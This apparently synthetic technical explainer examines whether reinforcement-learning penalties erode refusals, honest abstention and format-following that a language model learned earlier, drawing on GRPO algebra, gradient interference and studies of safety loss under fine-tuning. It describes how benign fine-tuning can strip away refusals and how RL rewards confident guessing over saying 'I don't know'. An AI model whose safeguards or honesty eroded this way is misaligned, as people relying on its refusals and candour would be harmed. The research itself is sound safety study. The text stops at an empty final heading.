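# Do penalties in reinforcement learning erode safety behaviours a model learned earlier?

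## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring what it does, then changing it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training to improve a model's mathematics, programming and use of software tools. By then the model has usually learnt to refuse harmful requests, to admit when it does not know something, and to keep to the format a user wants. The later RL often includes no examples of these behaviours, yet it changes the same weights, the numerical parameters that hold everything the model has learnt. Much of that change consists of penalising low-scoring answers, which makes them less likely. The question is whether these penalties erode the safety behaviours the model learnt earlier.

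### The stages of training

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers pretrain on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may list more questions about capitals.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. The judgements can train a reward model whose scores are used as rewards in RL, or they can be used more directly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In verifiable-reward RL, a program checks whether the answer is correct.

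Models mostly learn refusals in the first two stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data for every stage. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list in *Olmo 3* about 90,000 safety prompts among 2.27 million SFT examples, and about 12,000 among the 200,000 prompts for DPO. The RL stage uses roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

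Ettinger and colleagues also left out KL anchoring, a common safeguard, to allow less restricted updates. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models do the same. KL anchoring penalizes a model during training for its KL divergence from a frozen copy of itself from before RL. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the first model, of the log of each answer's probability under that model minus the log of its probability under the second.

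A safety-tuned model's refusals depend on weights that every RL update can alter, and often nothing in the new data helps maintain them. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes post-training as a sequence in which each round of updates risks eroding what earlier rounds established. Forgetting is the general name for a fall in performance on earlier tasks or behaviours after training on a new one.

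### The policy-gradient update

In one step of RL the model receives a prompt *x* and produces a trajectory *y*, meaning one complete output including any tool calls. The trajectory gets a reward *r*, and the weights θ then move according to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A = r - \text{group mean}.$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to that output, and the gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the output more likely. The advantage *A* sets the size and sign of the move. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, weights each sampled answer by its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

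Suppose a model answers one maths problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the total weight pushing answers up equals the total weight pushing answers down. If three answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the advantages in the first example to +1.73 and −0.58. Ettinger and colleagues skip this division because it inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard questions.

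No answer in the example received a negative reward. The negative advantages come entirely from subtracting the mean reward, and without a baseline the three wrong answers would have contributed nothing to the update. Lambert gives the standard result that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise. Averaged over enough samples from the current model, updates with and without the baseline therefore move the weights the same way, which makes it hard to blame negative advantages alone for the damage. If negative advantages do harm, the harm must come from the small number of samples in a real batch, the ways developers clip or reweight advantages, or samples that no longer match the model.

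Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current model and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. RL on language models is only approximately on-policy. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and from the second step on, the samples come from a slightly older model. SFT usually trains on answers the model didn't generate. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, treats this difference as central to why RL seems to forget less than SFT.

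### Three meanings of "penalty"

A penalised sample is a trajectory that scored below the baseline, which is usually the average score for its prompt. Its advantage is negative, so the update makes its tokens less likely. Even a good answer can be penalised if it scores below the baseline.

A penalty term is a deduction that a developer writes into the reward, for instance for excessive length or for taking a shortcut. It does not always make the advantage negative. For example, if a correct answer loses 0.5 for length in a group with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.375. The long answer's advantage is +0.125, so training makes it more likely. If the other three answers are instead short and correct, the mean rises to 0.875 and the long answer's advantage falls to −0.375. Training then makes it less likely, even though it is correct. KL anchoring is also often called a "KL penalty".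 Some implementations subtract it from the reward, where it affects the advantage, while standard GRPO adds it to the loss separately.

The rejected answer in a DPO pair has neither a reward nor a group. DPO widens the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers, measured against a reference model, and the rejected answer always contributes the downward part of the update. The rejected answer often comes from another model. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took preferred answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. Harm from such rejected answers is a reason to look for similar harm in RL, but it doesn't prove that RL causes it, because RL penalises samples that the model itself has just generated and so was reasonably likely to produce.

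### Direct and collateral erosion

Direct erosion is the loss of a behaviour because the new reward works against it. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models by RL on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On answerable problems, the reward was 1 for the correct solution and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earned no more than a wrong guess, while a guess had some chance of being correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model trained on that mixture declined 85%. Both runs used the same algorithm, including its penalties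 on some samples, so the choice of which answers to reward is a likelier explanation of the loss than the penalties.

Collateral erosion is the loss of a behaviour that the new reward neither encourages nor penalises. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark in which safety-tuned models are trained on a series of new tasks, and both instruction following and safety deteriorated. They discuss it as a case of continual fine-tuning, so it shows that collateral erosion happens, but not whether penalties can cause it.

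A behaviour should count as unrelated to an RL stage if it appears on prompts unlike the training prompts and no term in the reward scores it. Refusing to explain how to build a weapon meets both conditions when the RL is on mathematics. Saying "I don't know" to a defective maths problem meets neither, because the prompt resembles the training prompts and the reward assigns a value to exactly those words. Whether format-following is unrelated depends on the pipeline. Olmo 3's RL includes prompts with checkable instructions, and the 32B reasoning model's score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose from 80.6 after DPO to 89.0 after RL. Since RL trained this skill directly, the gain is not evidence about unrelated behaviour. Even refusals are not fully unrelated to RL in that pipeline, because a language model grades the answers to the general-chat prompts and may incidentally reward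 or punish a refusal.

Some cases fall in between. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an earlier open training recipe, and found that models became worse at declining unanswerable questions after RL on maths and checkable instructions. Many of the test questions had nothing to do with maths. The authors suspect that a clear-cut reward for definite answers also encourages models to give them when none exists. If so, the loss would be a direct effect of the reward, though it appears on prompts far from those used in training.

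### How researchers measure the behaviours, and what they miss

A **refusal test** sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it helps. It also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for reasoning models, uses three sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak) and one set of harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse (XSTest). Testing only harmless requests can also mislead, because a model that refuses fewer of them looks better even if it now helps with more harmful ones. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small models and then retrained them. One Qwen model originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. After layer removal and retraining without safety data, it refused 50%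 and 6%.

Refusals are also hard to detect reliably. The same study used a program that searches for stock phrases, and it missed every refusal with a typographic apostrophe, the kind Llama-3.2 writes. A corrected version agreed with hand labels on 92% of 240 responses. A more basic problem is that a model may behave safely without using a stock phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on safety answers without the refusal statement did comparably well on jailbreak tests, whose prompts try to get round safety training. If RL only changes how a model words its refusals, phrase-matching can wrongly count the change as lost safety.

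Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, instead have a language model judge whether a response gives substantive help with a harmful request. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that do. They judge the final answer and the visible reasoning separately, because a refusal can follow reasoning that already contains the harmful material, and they do not count a missing answer as a refusal. The unsafe rate also depends on the test conditions. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 1.7B, with no change to its weights, raised the rate from 31.7% to 40.8%. For the 7B Olmo 3 reasoning model, the rate fell from 8.9% after SFT to 7.6% after RL on one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, but rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on another, AILuminate.

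**Honesty.** Studies usually measure honesty through abstention, which means withholding a definite answer where none is possible. AbstentionBench covers 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstains, and use precision to catch models that abstain too often. Their automatic judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small changes in the scores may be noise. Shi and colleagues counted only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box as abstention, so a model that instead explained which number was missing would have failed.

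Both tests normally consider only the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning traces that expressed doubt and then ended in a confident answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise a problem as unsolvable and still fail to abstain. A model that abstains less often may therefore have changed in what it tends to say, while still understanding the problem as well as before. Abstention also does not cover deliberate deception or flattery, which a model could take up while still admitting ignorance about arithmetic.

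Tests of format-following, such as IFEval, give a model instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They are easy to run and objective, but they leave out instructions that take judgement to assess. Their scores are also noisy. Ettinger and colleagues found an average standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated runs of IFEval on the same model, so a one-point drop after RL is weak evidence of a real decline.

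### The comparison that would answer the question

One experiment to test this would train two copies of a safety-tuned model on a task such as competition maths, with a reward unrelated to refusals. The first copy would train on every sample. The second would train on the same prompts but without the trajectories that have a negative advantage, so in the group of four above it would learn only from the correct answer. Both copies would stop training at the same task score, then take the same safety tests as the starting model, under the same settings. A larger loss of safety in the first copy would point to the penalties as the cause. Equal losses would suggest that the damage comes from learning the task, regardless of which samples are used.

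Matching the task score is important because leaving out the three wrong answers removes half of the total weight in that group. After an equal number of steps, the second copy will often have changed less and so had less opportunity to forget. If an experiment matched only the number of steps, the effect of less training could look like a benefit of removing penalties. Few published experiments come close to the full design. Most of those that separate penalised from rewarded samples do not test safety, and most safety studies compare a model before and after a whole RL stage, with both kinds of sample mixed.

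## What a penalty does to token probabilities

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore produces 2,000 small penalties, one for each choice of token, and many of those tokens had nothing to do with the mistake.

### One token choice

At each position a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits *z* into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

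$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

Suppose the model sampled token *y*. Raising the logit of some token *v* changes the first part of log *p*(*y*) only if *v* is *y* itself, and it always changes the second part, at a rate of *p*(*v*). The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v=y] - p(v),$$

where the first term is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization*, derive the same expression. The update multiplies it by the advantage. A negative advantage lowers the sampled token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

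In this example, four candidate tokens, A, B, C and D, have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the step size is one unit. Penalising B changes their logits by +0.50, −0.70, +0.15 and +0.05. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives the probabilities in the third row of this table. The other rows show the results of penalising A or D instead.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
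| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After penalising A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| After penalising B | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| After penalising D | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Penalising B lowers its probability by about 0.18 and raises A's by slightly more. The difference comes from C and D, which both lose a little although neither was penalised. D had little probability to lose, but penalising it still raises A's by 0.08, and more than half of that gain comes from B and C.

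The less likely tokens lose probability because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. When D is penalised, C's logit rises by 0.15 but A's rises by 0.50, so C falls behind. For a very small step, the exact rule is that a token other than the penalised one gains only if its probability plus the penalised token's probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.365 here. By this rule, a tiny penalty on B would slightly raise C's probability. C loses in the table only because a unit step is large. Real steps are usually much smaller. Gao and colleagues compared token probabilities before and after updates for about a billion tokens and found the ratios tightly concentrated around 1.

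The calculation also assumes that training can adjust each logit directly. In practice, training changes the model's weights, which shifts the logits on many prompts at once.

### Squeezing and spreading

Researchers call this the squeezing effect because a penalty on an unlikely token squeezes probability out of the other less likely tokens and into the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses it as a property of gradient ascent, which takes an ordinary training step with the sign reversed. Many methods that reverse the sign lack the well-defined loss and known convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

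Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) state this effect as a lemma in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. A negative update on token *y* raises the logit of each alternative *v* in proportion to *p*(*y*)*p*(*v*), so the most likely candidate receives the largest increase unless it is the penalised token. If it is the penalised token, the distribution can flatten, as in the table's second row. The extra factor *p*(*y*) appears because they differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm. It is the same for every alternative, so it does not change which one gains most.

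Despite squeezing, penalties narrowed models' choices less than rewards did in experiments by Peng and colleagues, who tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked candidate tokens while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths. With ordinary GRPO, the sampled tokens increasingly coincided with the top candidate. Rewarding only correct answers strengthened that trend, and penalising only wrong answers slowed it without stopping it. This is probably because a model samples its top candidate most often, so that token also receives the most rewards.

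Gao and colleagues argue that negative gradients spread to many irrelevant tokens. A vocabulary can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, only a few of which make sense at any given position, and a penalty raises the logits of nearly all the rest. They acknowledge that this gives some protection against overfitting, but say it also makes training unstable, especially off-policy.

This is compatible with squeezing, because a token's logit can rise while its probability falls. A unit penalty raises the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million by only about a millionth. The leading token's logit rises far more, so the unlikely token usually still loses probability. With plain gradient steps on the logits, the spread is therefore tiny. It becomes a serious concern when an optimiser enlarges small gradients, as the most common ones do.

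The effect of a single training step is also limited evidence about a long training run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) accepts that squeezing describes one negative update in isolation, but warns against using it to explain training that combines penalties with rewards. The probabilities change after each step, and the rewards may reverse the penalties' effects.

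### Why rewards and penalties agree on average

The earlier result that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged follows from a short piece of algebra. If the samples come from the current model, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_y \nabla p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The same holds when *y* stands for a whole trajectory, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. A scheme with no penalties, which gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, therefore has the same expected gradient as one with only penalties, which gives 0 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. As Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, subtracting the group's average reward only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/*G* for a group of *G*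 answers.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, write the result in terms of the solve rate *s*, the fraction of answers to a prompt that are correct. Let *g*₊ be the average gradient of log-probability over correct answers and *g*₋ the average over wrong ones. Since the overall average is zero,

$$s\,g_+ = -(1-s)\,g_-.$$

The left side is the expected update from rewarding correct answers and ignoring wrong ones. The right side is the expected update from penalising wrong answers and ignoring correct ones.

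The four-token example shows how this can be true despite squeezing. Suppose B is correct and the other three tokens are wrong. For each wrong token, the table gives the change that penalising it makes to the logits, multiplied by how often the model samples that token.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising A (50% of samples) | −0.250 | +0.150 | +0.075 | +0.025 |
| Penalising C (15%) | +0.075 | +0.045 | −0.128 | +0.008 |
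| Penalising D (5%) | +0.025 | +0.015 | +0.008 | −0.048 |
| All penalties together | −0.150 | +0.210 | −0.045 | −0.015 |
| Only rewarding B (30%) | −0.150 | +0.210 | −0.045 | −0.015 |

The penalties on C and D also raise A, which is wrong too. But the model samples A ten times as often as D, and the penalties on A lower it by more than the others raise it. In total, the penalties raise only the correct token, by exactly as much as rewarding it would.

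When the baseline is the group average, correct answers supply a fraction 1 − *s* of the expected update and wrong answers supply *s*. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the wrong ones carry half of the total weight but supply only a quarter of the expected update. Leaving out the penalised wrong answers keeps the expected direction for that prompt but makes the step smaller. The step shrinks more on prompts the model usually solves, so training shifts towards harder prompts. That shift could cause a difference in safety between models trained with and without penalties, even if the penalties themselves are harmless.

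In practice, though, the two kinds of training produce different models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training only on correct answers improved accuracy on a single try but made the answers less varied, which hurt performance when the model had many tries. Training only on wrong answers improved performance however many tries the model had. So at least one of the conditions for the equality must not hold in real training.

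### What breaks the equality

Decugis and colleagues derive the equality assuming that samples come from the current model, the loss is summed over tokens without dividing by each answer's length, and advantages depend only on the group's rewards. The equality applies to an average over unlimited samples. Even then, models are guaranteed to change in the same way only if the optimiser follows the gradient unmodified.

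A group might contain only eight answers, and once their wording diverges, usually only one of them passes through any particular sequence of tokens. The model then receives a single penalty or reward for that sequence instead of the average in the table. If the one sample was D, the update raises the probability of A whether or not A is correct. These errors cancel over enough batches, but each one has already changed the weights by then.

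Penalties can also be noisier than rewards. In Decugis and colleagues' runs, wrong answers contained less probable tokens than correct ones, and improbable tokens tend to produce larger gradients. Wrong answers are also often longer. The effect on noise is modest unless the gap in gradient size is large. Decugis and colleagues calculate that using the average reward as the baseline stays within 10% of the best choice until one kind of answer has nearly twice the squared gradient of the other.

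Reusing old samples does more than add noise, because the average gradient is no longer zero. If a trainer applies five unit penalties in a row to one old sample of D, A rises from 0.50 to 0.93, B falls from 0.30 to 0.06, and D falls below 0.0001. Fresh sampling would have slowed this down, because after the first penalty the model would produce D only about once in 74 tries. With old samples, the penalty can keep lowering D's log-probability indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower limit.

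Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, identify this unlimited push as the destructive part of off-policy training. They trained Llama 3 8B on school maths problems and found that accuracy under plain REINFORCE fell substantially as the samples became staler. They also prove that the baseline changes the expected update in off-policy training. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the policy that produced the samples, and a negative one pulls it closer. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise concludes that the baseline can't be chosen freely in off-policy training.

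Avoiding penalties does not always make training more stable. Marek and Ryabinin trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles with a deliberate mismatch between the model that generated the answers and the model being trained. When the generating model stayed fixed, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training. When they replaced it with a new copy of the trained model after every step, those same rewards were the least stable, and rewards centred on the group average were the most stable. Their explanation is that rewards that are never negative pull the trained model towards its slightly distorted copy. The next copy then inherits the error and adds to it. They made the mismatch severe to see collapse within short runs, so the experiment does not show how quickly this happens in ordinary training.

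**Clipping.** A trainer can correct for stale samples by weighting each one by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. These weights can become very large, so most methods limit them. In Lambert's account of GRPO's clipping rule, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, and a penalised token stops once its probability has fallen by the same fraction. This limits repeated penalties within one batch. But the basic rule does not limit the penalty on a token whose probability has risen since sampling, and one popular variant raises the limit for rewarded tokens to 28% while keeping it at 20% for penalised ones. Rewards and penalties then no longer have the matching weights that the equality needs.

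The clipping rule also checks only the sampled token's probability ratio. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the change in a model's whole distribution includes a second term from all the other tokens, which this ratio doesn't measure. After a penalty on D, for example, clipping depends on how far D's probability has fallen but not on how far A's has risen.

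**Length normalisation.** The standard version of GRPO divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens. In Lambert's worked example, each token of a four-token answer gets a gradient of 0.25, and each token of a seven-token answer gets 0.14. If wrong answers run longer, each of their tokens therefore receives a weaker penalty. The division also changes the effect of a constant reward, which would otherwise cancel out on average. A positive constant would now raise the expected value of one divided by the answer's length, which favours short answers, while a negative constant would favour long ones. This is an inference from the algebra, not a finding of these papers.

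Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Decugis and colleagues analyse a simplified version of Adam acting on the model's final layer. Tokens that never appear in the batch receive only small side effects from other tokens' updates, and with plain gradient steps these are negligible. Under the simplified Adam, every such token moves by the same amount, however improbable it is, and the direction depends on whether the advantages in the batch sum to more or less than zero. These tokens all rise if penalties outweigh rewards, and the shared push disappears if the two balance. This is the strongest form of the worry about irrelevant tokens, and it depends on the balance between penalties and rewards.

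The researchers tested this by scaling the penalties (negative advantages) by different amounts while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Weakening the penalties concentrated probability on fewer tokens. Strengthening them spread probability more widely and, the researchers report, made the model forget behaviour learned in supervised fine-tuning. This forgetting is relevant to safety, but the evidence is limited to token probabilities, weight changes and task accuracy, with no test of refusals or honesty. Stronger penalties were not always bad for the task, and the researchers used them in their own method when the 7B model's choices were becoming too narrow.

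### Where the sign can matter

None of these papers applies the algebra to safety training, so the following conclusions are inferences. With fresh samples and balanced advantages, the expected update gives no reason to blame penalties more than rewards for lost safety behaviours. The case against penalties is stronger when a trainer reuses old samples or gives failures more total weight than successes. Tool-use training is especially likely to rely on old samples. Marek and Ryabinin note that staleness is worst in tasks such as agentic coding, where one attempt may finish in minutes and another may take hours or days.

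Whether a penalty weakens a behaviour would depend on how probable the behaviour's token is relative to the other candidates. If a model begins a refusal with a token that has a probability of 0.95, a penalty on another token at that position would make the refusal more likely. An expression of doubt with a probability of 0.05 in the middle of a maths solution is more vulnerable, because a penalty on another unlikely candidate would usually make it even less likely. But RL on maths rarely samples harmful requests, so whether its penalties affect refusals at all depends on how a change in shared weights carries over from one prompt to another.

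## How training on one task can reach behaviour on another

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on a maths problem can also change the answer to a harmful request. For a small step of size η, the change in the log-probability of another answer *y′* to another prompt *x′* is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, A\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big\rangle .$$

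The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. When it is positive, weight changes that make *y* more likely also make *y′* more likely, so penalising *y* makes *y′* less likely too. When it is negative, the same penalty makes *y′* more likely, and when it is zero, a small step has no effect on *y′*. This side effect of one task's updates on another is called gradient interference.

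In the model's final layer, the product splits into two factors. This layer turns a hidden state *h*, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, into logits. For one position in each answer, the product is

$$\langle h, h' \rangle \cdot \langle e_y - p,\; e_{y'} - p' \rangle ,$$

where *e*ᵧ − *p* is the earlier gradient on the logits, written as a list over all tokens. Whole answers add up such terms over every pair of positions, and earlier layers add terms of a similar form.

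Suppose the two hidden states have an inner product of 1 and only two opening words matter, "I" and "Sure". The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on a maths problem, and 0.9 and 0.1 on a harmful request, where "I" begins a refusal. If a penalised maths answer opened with "I", the second factor is 0.08, so the penalty makes the refusal less likely. If it opened with "Sure", the factor is −0.12 and the refusal becomes more likely. With a refusal probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, both values shrink tenfold, so small steps hardly affect refusals the model is nearly certain to give.

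The product is large when the hidden states are similar and the answers share opening words or format tokens, such as the marker that starts a block of reasoning. It is near zero when the hidden states are unrelated or the likely tokens do not overlap, as with a digit in a calculation and the word "cannot" in a refusal. The product can be near zero even between parts of the same trajectory. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compares gradients across 16 trajectories. Gradients from reasoning tokens were nearly perpendicular to gradients from tool-call tokens, while gradients from the same type of token pointed in similar directions across trajectories.

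Penalties can also limit interference. If all four answers to a maths problem open with the same token, they have the same gradient at that position. When one answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each, their contributions there cancel, provided the trainer does not divide by answer length. Without the three penalised answers, only the rewarded answer would contribute, and the shared opening would become more likely.

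### Gradient coupling in agents

Interference is easiest to observe when training samples are very similar. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. Successive prompts differ by only one new observation and the agent has few actions to choose from, so the samples are much more alike than school maths problems. The researchers took pairs of samples, made one gradient step on the first and measured how the probability of the second changed. It shifted noticeably, an effect they call gradient coupling, and the shift was largest when both samples had the same action in different situations.

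They use it to explain why agents keep repeating useless actions after GRPO, even though these repetitions occur more often in failed attempts. Suppose the agent takes a flawed action with probability *q*, and the action adds *r* to the risk of failure. Its expected contribution to the advantage is −*rq*(1 − *q*). This correction is strongest at *q* = 0.5. It fades as *q* approaches 1, because nearly every attempt then includes the flaw and the average reward already reflects the added risk of failure.

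Liu and colleagues model the effect of similar rewarded samples as a constant upward push. If the push is 0.05 and *r* is 0.4, an action with a probability of 0.3 gets a correction of 0.084, which is more than the push, so the action becomes less common. At a probability of 0.9, the correction is only 0.036, which is less than the push, so the action becomes even more common. In their experiments, the share of repetitions that the agent made consistently, in five of ten trials, increased during training.

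The proposed remedy also trains the agent to judge whether an action is good, which pushes the hidden states of good and bad actions apart. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average success on ALFWorld rose from 80.8% with GRPO alone to 86.5% with the added training. The gain fits the coupling explanation, although practice at judging actions could help in other ways.

In this case rewards strengthened bad actions, which is not evidence that penalties weaken good ones. Under the same formula penalties could do so, since reversing the sign of the advantage reverses the effect. But the samples affected each other strongly because they were so similar, and a maths problem and a harmful request have much less in common.

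### Why refusals may be fragile

Refusals are much more uniform than ordinary answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for the ordinary ones appeared in about 1% of answers. Changing the probability of a few opening tokens could therefore affect many refusals.

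Training on answers that share stock phrases also concentrates the gradients. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) shows mathematically that a repeated first token pulls the gradients of different examples towards a shared direction. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), pairing harmless prompts with refusals instead of helpful answers raised a measure of gradient concentration from 0.29 to 0.57. Gradients on harmful prompts stayed concentrated after the researchers controlled for the shared answers, so stock phrases are only part of the cause.

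In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when its weights shift slightly in different directions. The most sensitive directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning safety-tuned models on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from near zero to as much as 86%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10%. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the unsafe rate without changing the weights.

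Conflicting gradients do not fully explain this damage. Guo and colleagues compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, examples that conflicted least and random ones, and all three sets did comparable damage. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. The gradient itself changes as the weights move, so training that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions can bend towards them. If *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and *t* the training time, the weights move by

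$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \;\approx\; -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g .$$

If the first term misses the sensitive directions, the second can still move the model along them, by a distance that grows with *t*². The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by sixteen, but only early in training and only if the curvature points towards the sensitive directions.

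Springer and colleagues tested part of this account on two small models by measuring how much the final weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones when they trained all the weights. The separation was not clear with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. They did not measure curvature because it would have taken too much computation. The experiment therefore supports a link between sensitive directions and damage, but not the claim that curvature steers training into those directions.

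How much stock phrases matter is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to give either hard refusals or natural answers that explained the harm, then fine-tuned them further on harmless data. The rate of harmful answers rose by 26, 63 and 38 percentage points with hard refusals, and by 30, 60 and 26 points with natural answers. Every model ended up safer with natural answers than with hard refusals, but mostly because it had started out safer. Only the third model lost clearly less safety during the further fine-tuning.

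### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that stops refusing harmful requests might no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and comply anyway. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested which was the case in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained most versions with LoRA on one of five harmless datasets, with three random seeds each. For two models they also trained all the weights.

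The researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. Freezing the probes tests whether the original signal is still there, because a newly fitted probe could succeed by finding the information in a new place. They fitted the probes on 432 requests of each kind and tested them on another 288 of each.

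The probes read the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. In every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests, the probes at the last token of the request still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time.

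The signal changed just before the answer, where harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed where they were. The gap between the two groups, relative to their spread, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusal and 87% in the others. The more compliance had risen, the smaller the gap was (a rank correlation of −0.87).

Harmless maths data can weaken refusals. Training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, left refusals nearly intact in most models but raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

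The near-perfect scores depend partly on the test requests. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the gap at the end of the request. Probes also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. All 138 versions came from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, so Cao and colleagues' result can't show whether penalties have the same effect.

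### Two theorems that predict retention

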